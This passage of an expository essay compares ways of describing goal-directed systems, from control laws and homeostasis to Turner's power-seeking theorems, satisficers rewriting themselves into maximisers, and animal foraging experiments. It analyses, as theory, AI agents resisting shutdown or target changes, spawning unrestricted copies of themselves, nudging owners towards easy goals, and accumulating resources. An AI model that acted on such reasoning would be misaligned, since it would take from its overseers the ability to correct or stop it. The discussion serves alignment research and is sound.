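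These failures also occur in randomly chosen tasks. Abel and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that either produces a suitable reward for a task or shows that none exists, and they ran it on random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share without one rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

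### Every policy maximises something

The counterexamples depend on limiting what a reward can take into account. Without any limits, every behaviour maximises some reward, just as every control law minimised some cost. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows this for any policy by defining *U*(*h*, *a*) as 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. The policy gets the maximum at every step, so it maximises *U*.

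A robot that only twitches is therefore an expected utility maximiser, and so is an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. Neither can be exploited by a money pump. Shah rejects the argument that a highly intelligent AI must look like a utility maximiser and is therefore dangerous. Since even the twitching robot qualifies, looking like a utility maximiser does not imply having goals. Shah accepts that a system with an explicit utility function would probably pursue goals, because a system can explicitly represent only a fairly simple function.

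The construction works because *U* ranks whole histories. A utility function that ranks only momentary states cannot describe some behaviour. In the discussion under *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, a commenter describes an agent that always moves from state A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. If each move shows a preference, the agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, which no ranking of the three states allows. The essay's author replied that a utility function over histories can favour sequences in which B follows A. Under Conley's theorem, A, B and C all get the same number.

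Grace accepts the construction but replies that the pressure towards consistency still favours some behaviours over others. Suppose a creature values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls. If it becomes more consistent, it is much more likely to settle on about twelve than to start wanting one particular sequence of red and blue balls.

She also argues that a system's consistency depends on its internals as well as its behaviour. Two parked cars might each have a couple inside. One couple are happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars behave identically, so a utility function that favours staying parked fits both, but the second couple will probably drive off once they settle their argument.

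Grace's reply seems right about systems that contain something like preferences, but the statement that a system maximises some utility function still has no content on its own. Her car example relies on facts about the people inside, which are evidence of mechanism, and her ball example relies on some preferences being more likely than others. Shah could accept both examples, since his argument concerns only what we can infer from intelligence alone.

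### Measures of goal-directedness

Researchers who want to measure goal-directedness from behaviour have to exclude utility functions like Shah's or give them little weight. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) let an observer exclude them by considering only utility functions over variables other than the system's own actions.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and then moves one way. The measure compares two predictions of its move. One is a coin toss. The other assumes that the mouse gets the cheese as often as it really does, but is otherwise as random as possible. For a mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the improvement is

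0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the utility function predicts its moves equally well with the sign flipped. Doubling the utilities changes none of these scores. If we used the mouse's own movements as the outcome, every mouse with a fixed rule would get the maximum, as would the twitching robot.

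The measure gives low scores for goals that are easy to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid with a cliff by extending the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. The optimal policy's score for the true goal fell because more policies did well. Its score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares, and so appeared to be pursuing a narrower goal.

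Staying in a viable region is often a very easy goal. Suppose we ask how well "stay on the track" predicts the behaviour of a cart standing still at 5 metres. The cart is well inside the kernel, so a controller that always survives but is otherwise as random as possible would choose among the three accelerations almost evenly. Predicting from that controller is hardly better than guessing, so the cart would score close to zero even if its designer gave it no other goal. The score would rise only near the edge of the kernel, where survival rules out some actions. MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, which is the right reading here.

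Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, weight the candidate descriptions instead of excluding them. They compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A "device" follows a rule from inputs to outputs, while an "agent" pursues a goal, possibly with mistakes. Each kind starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule updates these probabilities as the system acts. In the general version, a description that takes *n* bits to write down gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a utility function that lists every movement gets almost no weight.

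They tested a simpler version on a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. Described as an agent, the triangle has the goal of reaching one of the balloons, with each equally likely to be the target. Described as a device, its next move depends on its last move and what is in front of it. Suppose the triangle is already moving right when we start watching, and it takes ten more steps right, straight towards the red balloon and away from the others, with empty squares still ahead.

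Under the agent explanation, this has a probability of about 1/4 × 1/11, or 2.3%, where 1/4 is the chance of choosing red and 1/11 is the chance of ten correct moves, averaged over all possible error rates. Under the device explanation, the probability is 1/286, or 0.35%, averaged over all the ways the triangle might respond to an empty square. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 2.3/(2.3 + 0.35), or about 87%.

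Simplicity also explains why we ordinarily describe some systems by their goals and not others. A falling stone could be described as having the goal of reaching the ground, but that goal does not explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws do. The neural network that chooses moves for the Go program AlphaGo is a huge list of numbers, but the goal of winning at Go can be stated in a few words.

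"Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin" scores a system by roughly the length of the shortest description of its behaviour minus the length of the shortest description in terms of a utility function. An AI that finds endless ways to make paperclips would score very high. A pocket calculator would score close to zero, because stating its goal means stating what it computes. A utility function that gives every outcome 0 is very short, and every policy maximises it. To handle this, the essay adds to the second length the information needed to pick out the actual behaviour from all the behaviour that a utility function allows. If a cart always parks in the same place, the same addition would count against describing it by its allowed region alone.

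These weights depend on the observer's choices. Orseau and colleagues point out that a device description can include a general planning program and a goal, so it need only be longer than the agent description by the length of the planner. They suggest also penalising explanations that take a long time to compute, which reduces the problem but adds another choice. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle, since a system generally has many interpretations as an agent.

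The choice of candidate goals can also favour one of the five descriptions. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares the probability of getting a policy by optimising a random reward function with the probability of getting it by picking a policy at random. In small simulated environments, the policies that scored as goal-directed tended to reach more states and spend less time repeating the same one. That pattern may be typical of maximising a random reward, but the test could miss systems whose goal is to stay where they are. A cart resting at its attractor and a thermostat in a room at the right temperature both keep repeating the same state.

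Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on the borderline, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Similarly, for the cart with damping 1.414, "minimise the integral of *y*² + *a*²" is about as short as "accelerate at −*y* − 1.414*v*", and perhaps slightly shorter, since the number 1.414 follows from minimising the integral. With damping 1, the law is just as short, but the simple integral no longer fits, so the mechanical description is better.

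## What each description predicts after a disturbance, in surplus and under threat

After seeing what a system does, we can choose a utility function, a target or an allowed region to fit its behaviour. To get different predictions from the descriptions, we have to choose a simple version of each before the experiment.

Suppose we build five carts, each with a controller based on one description:

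- The attractor controller follows the spring-and-damper law and aims for rest at 5 metres.
- The manifold controller aims for zero velocity and corrects nothing else.
- The viability controller acts only when the cart would otherwise leave its viability kernel.
- The distribution controller keeps the cart's positions over time close to a bell curve centred on 5 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre.
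- The maximiser gets 10.5 points for stopping at a station at 2 metres, or 10 points for stopping at one at 8 metres, and loses 1 point for each second it takes.

### A push, a surplus and a threat

Each cart is at 5 metres when a shove sends it to the right at 0.5 metres per second. The attractor controller lets it travel about 23 centimetres, then brings it back to 5 metres. The manifold controller brakes fully, stops the cart after 12.5 centimetres and leaves it there. The viability controller does nothing for almost ten seconds, because the cart still has room to stop, then brakes at 9.875 metres. The distribution controller need not bring its cart back quickly, because 5.2 metres is an ordinary position on its bell curve. If someone held its cart at exactly 5 metres for an hour and then let go, the cart would start to wander again, whereas the attractor controller's cart would stay at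 5 metres.

The maximiser would have gone left without the shove. Both stations are 3 metres away and the fastest trip to either takes 3.46 seconds, so the left station is worth 7.04 points and the right one 6.54. After the shove, the trip to the left takes 4.04 seconds and the trip to the right 3.04, so the left station is worth 6.46 points and the right one 6.96. The cart therefore goes right and stops 6 metres from where it would otherwise have stopped. A maximiser with a different utility function, such as minus the squared distance from the midpoint, would return to 5 metres as the attractor controller does, so this push could not distinguish the two.

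In a surplus, the system has already met its goal and has resources to spare. The attractor controller leaves its cart at 5 metres even when a full battery would let it drive all day. If the maximiser can collect points on every visit to a station, it will keep driving between stations as long as each trip raises its total score.

A threat is a danger that has not yet changed the system's state. For example, a cart at rest at 9.9 metres might be shoved at any time, giving it a speed of 0.5 metres per second. It would then need 12.5 centimetres to stop, but it has only 10. The manifold controller does nothing, because the cart isn't moving, and neither does an attractor controller with its target at 9.9 metres. A viability controller that allows for the shove moves the cart 2.5 centimetres to the left and then stops. A maximiser compares the expected losses from staying and moving. If it earns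 1 point a minute more at 9.9 metres than slightly further left, and the shove has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming in any minute, it moves only if it would lose more than 1,000 points in a crash.

| Simple form | After a push | In a surplus | Under threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point attractor | Returns to the same point | Stays there | Does nothing until its state changes |
| Target manifold | Corrects only the part of the error that matters | Leaves the surplus unused | Does nothing until the controlled quantity changes |
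| Viable region | May do nothing until it nears a limit | May do anything safe | Moves out of reach of the worst case, then may stop |
| Preferred distribution | Drifts back to its usual spread | Keeps its usual spread, so avoids unusual plenty as well as shortage | Avoids plans that make rare outcomes likely |
| Maximiser | Replans, and may end up elsewhere | Uses the surplus to get more | Reduces the danger while that is worth the cost |

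### Powers's test for the controlled variable

William Powers, the American founder of perceptual control theory, turned disturbing a system into a general method for finding out what it controls. His theory is that people and animals act to keep their perceptions close to internal reference values. *Control blindness* gives the example of someone in a shower who compares the temperature they feel with the temperature they want and turns the hot tap until the difference disappears.

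*To Mix or Not To Mix?* describes the test's procedure for research on psychological therapies. The experimenter guesses which variable the person is controlling and disturbs it. If the person cancels the effect of the disturbance, the experimenter keeps the guess. If not, the experimenter makes another guess.

To judge whether a system has cancelled an effect, we need to know how large the effect would have been without control. Suppose opening a window would cool an unheated room by 6 degrees. If the temperature falls by only half a degree and the boiler starts working harder, the heating system is probably controlling temperature. If the humidity changes as much as it would in an unheated room, the system isn't controlling humidity. By this test, the attractor controller controls both the position and velocity of the carts, while the manifold controller controls only velocity. In the earlier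 example of two carts with a fixed total, only the total would count as controlled, not the position of each cart.

Simply recording what a system does can be misleading. A boiler burns more fuel on cold days while the room stays near 20 degrees, so records would show almost no correlation between heating and room temperature, even though the heating warms the room. Fuel use would correlate strongly with the weather, which the heating system does not control. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) works through control loops in which a cause has almost no correlation with its effect. *Living Control Systems*, a review of honeybee behaviour, therefore concludes that researchers can identify a controlled variable only by disturbing it.

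The size of the disturbance also matters. "When causation does not imply correlation" points out that the system has to be able to cope with it. A shove of more than about 3.16 metres per second from the midpoint would send any of our carts off the track, whichever controller it had. The viability controller would not respond to a small shove, so an experimenter might conclude that it controls nothing. To find an allowed region, we have to push the system near its limits as well as in the middle. *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (2026) makes a related criticism of psychology experiments, which usually compare a few conditions and are not designed to show how behaviour unfolds over time.

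Sometimes it is hard to tell which of two variables a system controls. People running to catch a ball might be controlling the velocity of its image in their eyes, or its acceleration. *Ensoul* (2023), a proposal for low-power intelligent machines, describes how researchers built a model controller for each variable and found evidence for velocity. It also notes that the test doesn't reveal which other variables a system could control, or how to change the system's reference value.

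The test is evidence about fit more than mechanism, since a marble in a bowl also cancels the effect of a push.

### Knowing when to stop

The surplus test matters for AI safety because many worries about AI concern systems that keep seeking more however much they have. Roland Pihlakas, who builds safety tests for AI, thinks designers should copy homeostasis. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025), he points out that living things have several needs, each with a healthy range, that too much is harmful as well as too little, and that eating twice as much doesn't make up for having nothing to drink.

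Pihlakas expects an AI with goals of this kind to behave differently in three ways. It would stop once it had met its targets, for example after making about 100 paperclips if it needed to make 100. It would tolerate interruption because it would have little reason to prevent people from giving it new targets. And it would avoid extremes because pushing one variable very far would usually move others away from their targets.

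One formula he suggests is

Reward = −Σ *w*ᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²,

where *w*ᵢ is the importance of each need. Suppose an animal needs 10 units of food and 10 of water, with equal weights of 1. If it has 20 units of food and no water, its reward is −100 − 100 = −200, whereas 10 of each gives 0. Simply adding up food and water would score both cases at 20. Squaring also directs effort to the most urgent need. The first unit of water raises the reward by 19, and the tenth raises it by only 1.

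This formula is a scalar objective, and an agent that follows it is a maximiser. Pihlakas is therefore contrasting maximising a quantity that has a peak with maximising one that can always increase. The difference is still important, and it predicts that an agent with its needs met and no uncertainty about the future will ignore a surplus.

Uncertainty weakens the prediction. The expected value of a squared error is

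E(target − actual)² = (target − average)² + variance,

so an agent can be on target on average and still gain by becoming more certain. Suppose the paperclip AI expects to have 100 clips, but its count could be wrong by a standard deviation of 1. The expected penalty is 1. If recounting and correcting the number halves the standard deviation, the penalty falls to 0.25, and another round reduces it to about 0.06. Guarding the clips helps too. If there is a one in a million chance that a thief will take all 100, the expected penalty is 100² ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.01, and a wall around the clips could remove it.

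These gains soon become tiny, so even a small penalty for checking or guarding would make the AI stop. But an AI with no other needs and no penalty for effort never has a reason to stop. Pihlakas recognises this danger with safety rules, where an AI might use enormous resources to verify that it had caused no harm. He recommends building diminishing returns into those rules as well.

The formula doesn't guarantee that an agent will tolerate interruption either. Suppose an AI keeps a building at 20 degrees and its owner wants to change the target to 18. If the AI plans ahead using its present target, it loses 2² = 4 points for every hour at 18 degrees, so it has a reason to prevent the change. If the formula instead uses whatever target is current, the AI may have a reason to persuade the owner to choose an easy one. Pihlakas wants agents to assume that targets can change, and to neither resist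 nor cause changes, but acknowledges that the details still need work.

He also lists problems that arise when an agent has several needs. An agent that kept food and water perfectly balanced at every moment would spend most of its time running between them. It might also give all its attention to a need it could never meet, because that need would always be the furthest from its target. Some useful things, such as money, have no natural limit.

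### Building a maximiser

A commenter on Pihlakas's essay raised a different objection, using the example of an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin but finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. The AI wouldn't build a fortress around the bin, because that is too much work, but it could rent a server and run a copy of itself without the code that makes it lazy. The copy would work tirelessly to make the 100 paperclips more secure.

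Pihlakas replied that homeostasis is one necessary property of a safe agent and that he never meant it to be sufficient. He also argued that making the copy would have a downside for the AI. He said a well-designed agent would have many goals, count damage done by its copy as its own, and give the copy the same goals. This answers the commenter's example, in which the AI cares only about paperclips. But safety then depends on which goals the agent has, because it has no reason to stop its copy from damaging something those goals don't cover.

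Armstrong (2011) raised the worry before this exchange, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. The paper considers an agent that is content with any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. If its utility is the number of paperclips and its threshold is 9, a 90% chance of ten paperclips is enough. Armstrong points out that a maximiser with the same utility function would do at least as well on average, unless others penalise it for being a maximiser. So a satisficer that can rewrite its own code may find it easier to reach the threshold by becoming a maximiser than by working out a complicated plan.

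One reader gave an example in which a satisficer needs to become a maximiser. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total is 8.5, below her target. If she first becomes a maximiser, she will wait for the 10, and her expected total is 9. Other readers replied that she could get the same result without rewriting herself, by judging whole strategies instead of single choices.

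Armstrong's argument shows that a satisficer could accept becoming a maximiser, but not that it would want to, as his title claims. Any other plan that reaches the threshold is equally acceptable. A satisficer with a threshold of 9 could choose either a certain 20 paperclips or a 90% chance of an astronomical number, whereas a maximiser would take the gamble. Like a viability description, a threshold predicts little until someone adds a rule for choosing among acceptable options. Designers should therefore worry more that a satisficer's goal gives it no reason to avoid building a maximiser than that it will want to build one.

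### Staying alive under risk

The viability controller could make the cart safe from a shove by moving it 2.5 centimetres, after which it had nothing left to do. Real dangers seldom disappear completely. If a system has a probability *p* of failing at each step, its chance of surviving *n* steps is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With a 1% risk per step, the chance of surviving 100 steps is 37%. The chance rises to 61% if the risk is 0.5%, and to 90% if it is 0.1%. An allowed region does not rank these risks, so a system that always prefers the lowest one is maximising its probability of survival.

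A designer could avoid this by requiring only a set level of safety. If the requirement is a 60% chance of surviving 100 steps, a risk of 0.5% per step is low enough and the system can stop. But the designer has to choose both the 60% and the 100 steps, and the number of steps matters a lot. Over 1,000 steps, the same risk leaves a survival chance of only 0.7%, and reaching 60% requires a risk of about 0.05% per step.

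A system that aims to survive for ever, as the definition of the viability kernel requires, has to keep reducing its risk of failure, because under any constant risk its chance of survival falls towards zero. For example, if its risk starts at 1% per step and halves every 100 steps, it has about a 13% chance of never failing. An agent might reduce its risk this way by storing supplies, making spare parts and removing possible threats, which is much like what people fear from a maximiser.

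Over a fixed period, the gains from reducing risk shrink as the risk falls. Halving a risk of 0.01% per step raises the chance of surviving 100 steps from 99.0% to 99.5%, and an agent with other goals may reasonably not bother. So a survival goal becomes extreme under risk mainly when the horizon is very long and the agent cares about nothing else.

### Power-seeking

Staying alive and gathering resources also help with many goals other than survival. Alexander Turner and his colleagues set out to prove a version of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there. As Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains, the formula is

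Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)],

where *V*\* is the best total reward available from state *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being there now and γ is the discount. Subtracting *R*(*s*) means that only the future counts, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent cares only about where it ends up, and every final state has a random reward between 0 and 1. If it can reach only one final state, it gets 1/2 on average. If it can choose between two, the better one averages 2/3, and the best of three averages 3/4. Shutdown leads only to itself, so it leaves the agent with one final state.

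The main theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. If the options after the first action include a copy of all the options after the second, then the first is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the second. The count starts from any one reward function and includes every way of reassigning its rewards to different states. Turner and his colleagues show that the result isn't true by definition by giving a case in which moving to a state with power 3/4 is less likely to be optimal than moving to one with power 2/3.

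Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend the result to agents that don't maximise. In their example, based on Pac-Man, a player can be killed by a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible utility functions. The table shows how many of them make survival more likely than death. The "weighted random" rule chooses at random but strongly favours higher utilities, and the satisficer picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 3.

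| Decision rule | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Minimise utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted random | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisfice | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The satisficer ties whenever death is worth 5 or 10, because death and one fruit then both meet the threshold. Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for quantilisers, which choose at random from the best few per cent of options, and for any rule that depends only on expected utilities. An agent that always chose death would be an exception, because changing its utility function would not change what it did. Turner and Tadepalli expect better learning algorithms to show the tendency more strongly, since an algorithm must be able to find an option before anyone can direct it there. For example, DQN, an older algorithm, never learns to leave the first room of the game Montezuma's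 Revenge, whatever reward it is given.

These results refute the idea that giving up maximisation is enough to remove the tendency. They also show that the tendency depends little on how ambitious the agent is. The agent survives in two of the three outcomes, so one that minimises utility survives as often as one that maximises it, and one that picks an outcome at random survives two times out of three.

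Thorstad challenges this kind of counting with a thought experiment. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either this is true, and designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or capable agents would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same, so counting states does not predict what they will do. The box of coins raised the same difficulty, since the size of a target depended on whether we counted totals or arrangements.

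Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the utility function it has, not on rearrangements of it. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could have had those values reversed, but that doesn't make robbery likely. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would create many more rearrangements that favour crime without making the person more dangerous. Whether an AI ends up with harmful goals depends on its training, which the theorem does not model.

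Thorstad's other objection is that avoiding shutdown is far less extreme than taking control of humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he cares about other things too. Turner (2022) is more worried, and in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* takes the theorems to suggest that a very intelligent agent would probably resist correction, because most possible goals conflict with human ones.

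Thorstad's objections seem right about what the theorem proves, since it counts reward functions and doesn't measure how likely training is to produce them. But the ordinary argument that agents have reason to avoid shutdown doesn't depend on that count. It applies to any agent that plans ahead and still has something to achieve that it can't achieve after shutdown. The strength of the reason depends on the agent's goal. An AI that has to keep a room at 20 degrees for a century has more reason to stay on than one that has finished making its paperclips and doesn't need to guard them.

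*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a version of the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but notes that in many situations none of an agent's options gives it clearly more power than the others, so the claim predicts little. The claim predicts more when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

### Aiming for a range

Some designers try to avoid maximisation by specifying which outcomes are acceptable. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that keeps several quantities separate and tries to bring their expected totals into an "aspiration set". For example, an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each defines a set in which buying eleven pieces is no better than buying ten.

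The agent needs a model of its environment, which must be finite and never return to an earlier state. In principle, the agent works backwards from the end to find which expected totals are still possible from each state, much as Saint-Pierre's algorithm finds the states from which survival is possible. The sets of possible totals can have complicated shapes, so the agent uses simpler shapes that fit inside them. After each step, it updates its aspiration to allow for what it has already collected and makes sure the new one is still achievable.

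Suppose an agent has two steps to collect between 9 and 11 units, and can collect 0 to 8 units at each step. It can still reach the goal after collecting any amount from 1 to 8 in the first step. If it collects 8, it needs 1 to 3 more. If it collects only 1, it needs at least 8 more, which is the most it can collect in the second step. Dima and colleagues use this freedom to add safety criteria, so the agent can choose the more cautious of several acceptable actions.

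The guarantee applies only to averages. A coin flip between 0 and 20 units has an expected total of 10, so it meets the aspiration even though it never produces an acceptable amount. A designer who cares about single runs needs a safety criterion that penalises such gambles.

Aiming for a range does not avoid Turner and Tadepalli's result either. If the Pac-Man player accepts only outcomes worth between 4 and 6, it always chooses the one worth 5. That outcome is a fruit under four of the six utility functions and death under two, the same split as for a maximiser. A range does remove the reason to collect more than the upper limit, which is what matters in a surplus. But an agent that can write programs might still meet its aspiration by running a maximiser, unless its safety criteria rule that out.

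## Whether animals maximise intake or regulate needs

An animal that maximised its intake would want food as much after a large meal as before one. A rat that has eaten enough usually stops pressing a lever for more, as if it were aiming for a range. But the rat could still be maximising value, if the value of food to it depends on the state of its body.

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) turned this possibility into a theory. Theories of homeostasis explain what a thirsty animal needs, but not how it learns the way to a river. Reinforcement learning explains how animals learn from rewards such as water, but leaves open what makes them rewarding. The paper connected the two through "drive", an idea the psychologist Clark Hull made popular in the 1940s. In Hull's theory, things are rewarding because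 they reduce a need.

### Reward as a fall in drive

The theory describes an animal's body as a list of numbers *H* = (*h*₁, *h*₂, …), such as its glucose level and temperature, each with a set point *h*ᵢ\*. Drive is a measure of the distance from the set points:

*D*(*H*) = (Σ |*h*ᵢ\* − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*).

The exponents *n* and *m* determine how fast drive grows as the body moves away from its set points. If an outcome changes the body by *K*, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

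*r* = *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H* + *K*).

Suppose *n* is 4, *m* is 2 and food is the only need, so drive is the square of the deficit. A meal supplies 2 units. For an animal 10 units short, the meal lowers drive from 100 to 64, so it is worth 36. For an animal 4 units short, the same meal lowers drive from 16 to 4, so it is worth 12. For a full animal, the meal raises drive from 0 to 4, so it is worth −4.

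Other needs also affect the value of food. If the animal that is 4 units short of food is also 10 units short of water, the meal is worth about 1.2 instead of 12. Keramati and Gutkin chose exponents with this property because needs seem to compete in real animals. Hunger, for example, suppresses sexual behaviour. With the sum of squared errors that Pihlakas suggested for AI, thirst would not change the value of food.

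An animal that maximises these rewards also keeps its body near the set points, provided that it discounts the future. Let *D*₀ be its drive at the start, *D*₁ its drive after one step, and so on, with a discount of γ per step. Its total reward is

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + γ(*D*₁ − *D*₂) + γ²(*D*₂ − *D*₃) + …

Every drive after *D*₀ appears twice, once with a minus sign and once, multiplied by an extra γ, with a plus sign. Collecting these terms gives

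*D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …).

The animal can't change *D*₀, and the second bracket is its total discounted deviation from the set points. So if γ is less than 1, the policy that maximises total reward also minimises total deviation. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the set point, but the algebra also works for endless paths if drive stays bounded.

For example, suppose an animal is 10 units short of food and its reward at each step is the drop in its squared deficit. It could reduce the deficit to 6, then 2, then 0, or let it grow to 12 before reducing it to 6 and then 0. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the total reward is 96.0 for the direct route and 82.4 for the detour. Without discounting, both totals are 100, because the animal later regains the reward it lost by getting hungrier.

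Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals discount future rewards because discounting gives them a reason to stay near their set points. This explanation depends on defining reward as a change in drive. If an animal were instead penalised at every step in proportion to its current drive, it would have a reason to stay near its set points even without discounting.

The proof shows that maximising reward and regulating needs are compatible, but it doesn't show that animals regulate anything. The algebra would work equally well if drive kept falling with every extra meal instead of being lowest at a healthy body weight, and the animal would then eat as much as it could. Whether animals regulate depends on how drive actually varies with their internal state, which only experiments can show.

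### Learning what the body will need

Keramati and Gutkin use a 1980 experiment as a test case. Each day, rats were given a distinctive cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters presented the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. The rats had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance. A system that corrects only present errors would not do this. A simulated learner rewarded for reducing drive acquired the same response, because warming up early reduced the total temperature deviation over the day.

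Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that sent the same amount straight to their stomachs. This is harder for the theory to explain, because if falling drive were the reward, they should have learned to peck both. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain uses taste to estimate how much a drink will reduce drive, and treats that estimated reduction as the reward. This would also explain why animals like saccharin, which contains no calories.

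Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review later work on the theory. They cite newer experiments in which mice did learn to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better, so effects inside the body seem to matter as well as taste. The theory now covers needs that affect each other. During an infection, for example, a fever moves temperature away from its set point but can bring the whole body back to health sooner. Exploration remains a difficulty, since an animal that has found water has to decide when to leave and look for food. The review is sympathetic to the theory, as one would expect with Gutkin as a co-author, and much of the evidence it cites comes from simulations.

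### A sudden appetite for salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a change in the body can alter the value of something without new learning. They trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall. One lever always appeared, together with a sound, before water about three times as salty as the sea was squirted into the rat's mouth. Another came before sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever and backed away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

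After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that make the body act as if it lacks sodium, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day, although strong salt had only ever tasted disgusting to them. Their responses to the other two levers didn't change. When the rats had recovered their sodium balance, the salt lever lost most of its attraction, again before they had retasted the solution.

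A learner that stored one value for each lever would have kept avoiding the salt until it tasted salt in the new state. Even a learner that stored a separate value for each bodily state would have had no value for a state it had never been in. The rats' behaviour fits a version of Keramati and Gutkin's theory in which the animal predicts what will follow the lever and works out how much that outcome would reduce its present drive. The rats would also need some inborn link between the taste of salt and a lack of sodium.

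Robinson and Berridge prefer an older account, which *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) sets out mathematically. In a simplified form, a cue's attraction is its learned value plus the logarithm of a factor κ that depends on the state of the body. If the learned value is −2, the attraction is −2 when κ is 1 and about 2.6 when κ is 100. κ must change only for salt, since the drugs made neither of the other levers more attractive. Drive explains this more directly, because only salt reduces a lack of sodium.

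Brain recordings show a similar reversal. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the taste of salt normally reduced the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its resting level. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks in activity than sugar did.

These results rule out a fixed value for salt, but not a utility function that depends on the body's state. They also may not extend to everything a rat learns. In some earlier experiments, salt-depleted rats did not perform actions that had previously produced salt until they had tasted salt while depleted. Robinson and Berridge think their results differed because their lever was a distinctive signal for salt and could become attractive in itself.

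### Juncos on a budget

While the salt experiment changed what the rats needed, Thomas Caraco's experiments with small birds called juncos changed how likely the birds were to get enough food. A junco that runs out of energy overnight dies, so its best choice at dusk depends on how much food it still needs. Suppose it has one choice left, between a dish with four seeds and a dish with an equal chance of having one seed or seven. If it needs three more seeds to survive the night, the four-seed dish guarantees survival and the variable dish gives it a 50% chance. If it needs five, it will die if it chooses the four-seed dish, but the variable dish still gives it a 50% chance.

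The bird in this example must stay above a limit, as in viability theory, but it chooses by maximising its probability of survival. A bird that maximised its average intake would have no preference between the dishes, because both contain four seeds on average.

In *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos* (1981), Caraco tested the prediction in 84 experiments with four birds. At 10 degrees, a junco needed about 765 millet seeds a day, and still needed 602 after an early feed. Caraco then withheld food for one to four hours and fed the bird at a fixed rate, which would supply 900 seeds by nightfall in the best condition and 270 in the worst. In each experiment, the bird tried both dishes 12 times and then made 25 free choices between them. Caraco counted 18 or more choices of one dish as a preference.

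| Food supply | Preferred safe dish | Preferred risky dish | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than enough | 26 | 2 | 6 |
| About enough | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| Too little | 0 | 19 | 1 |

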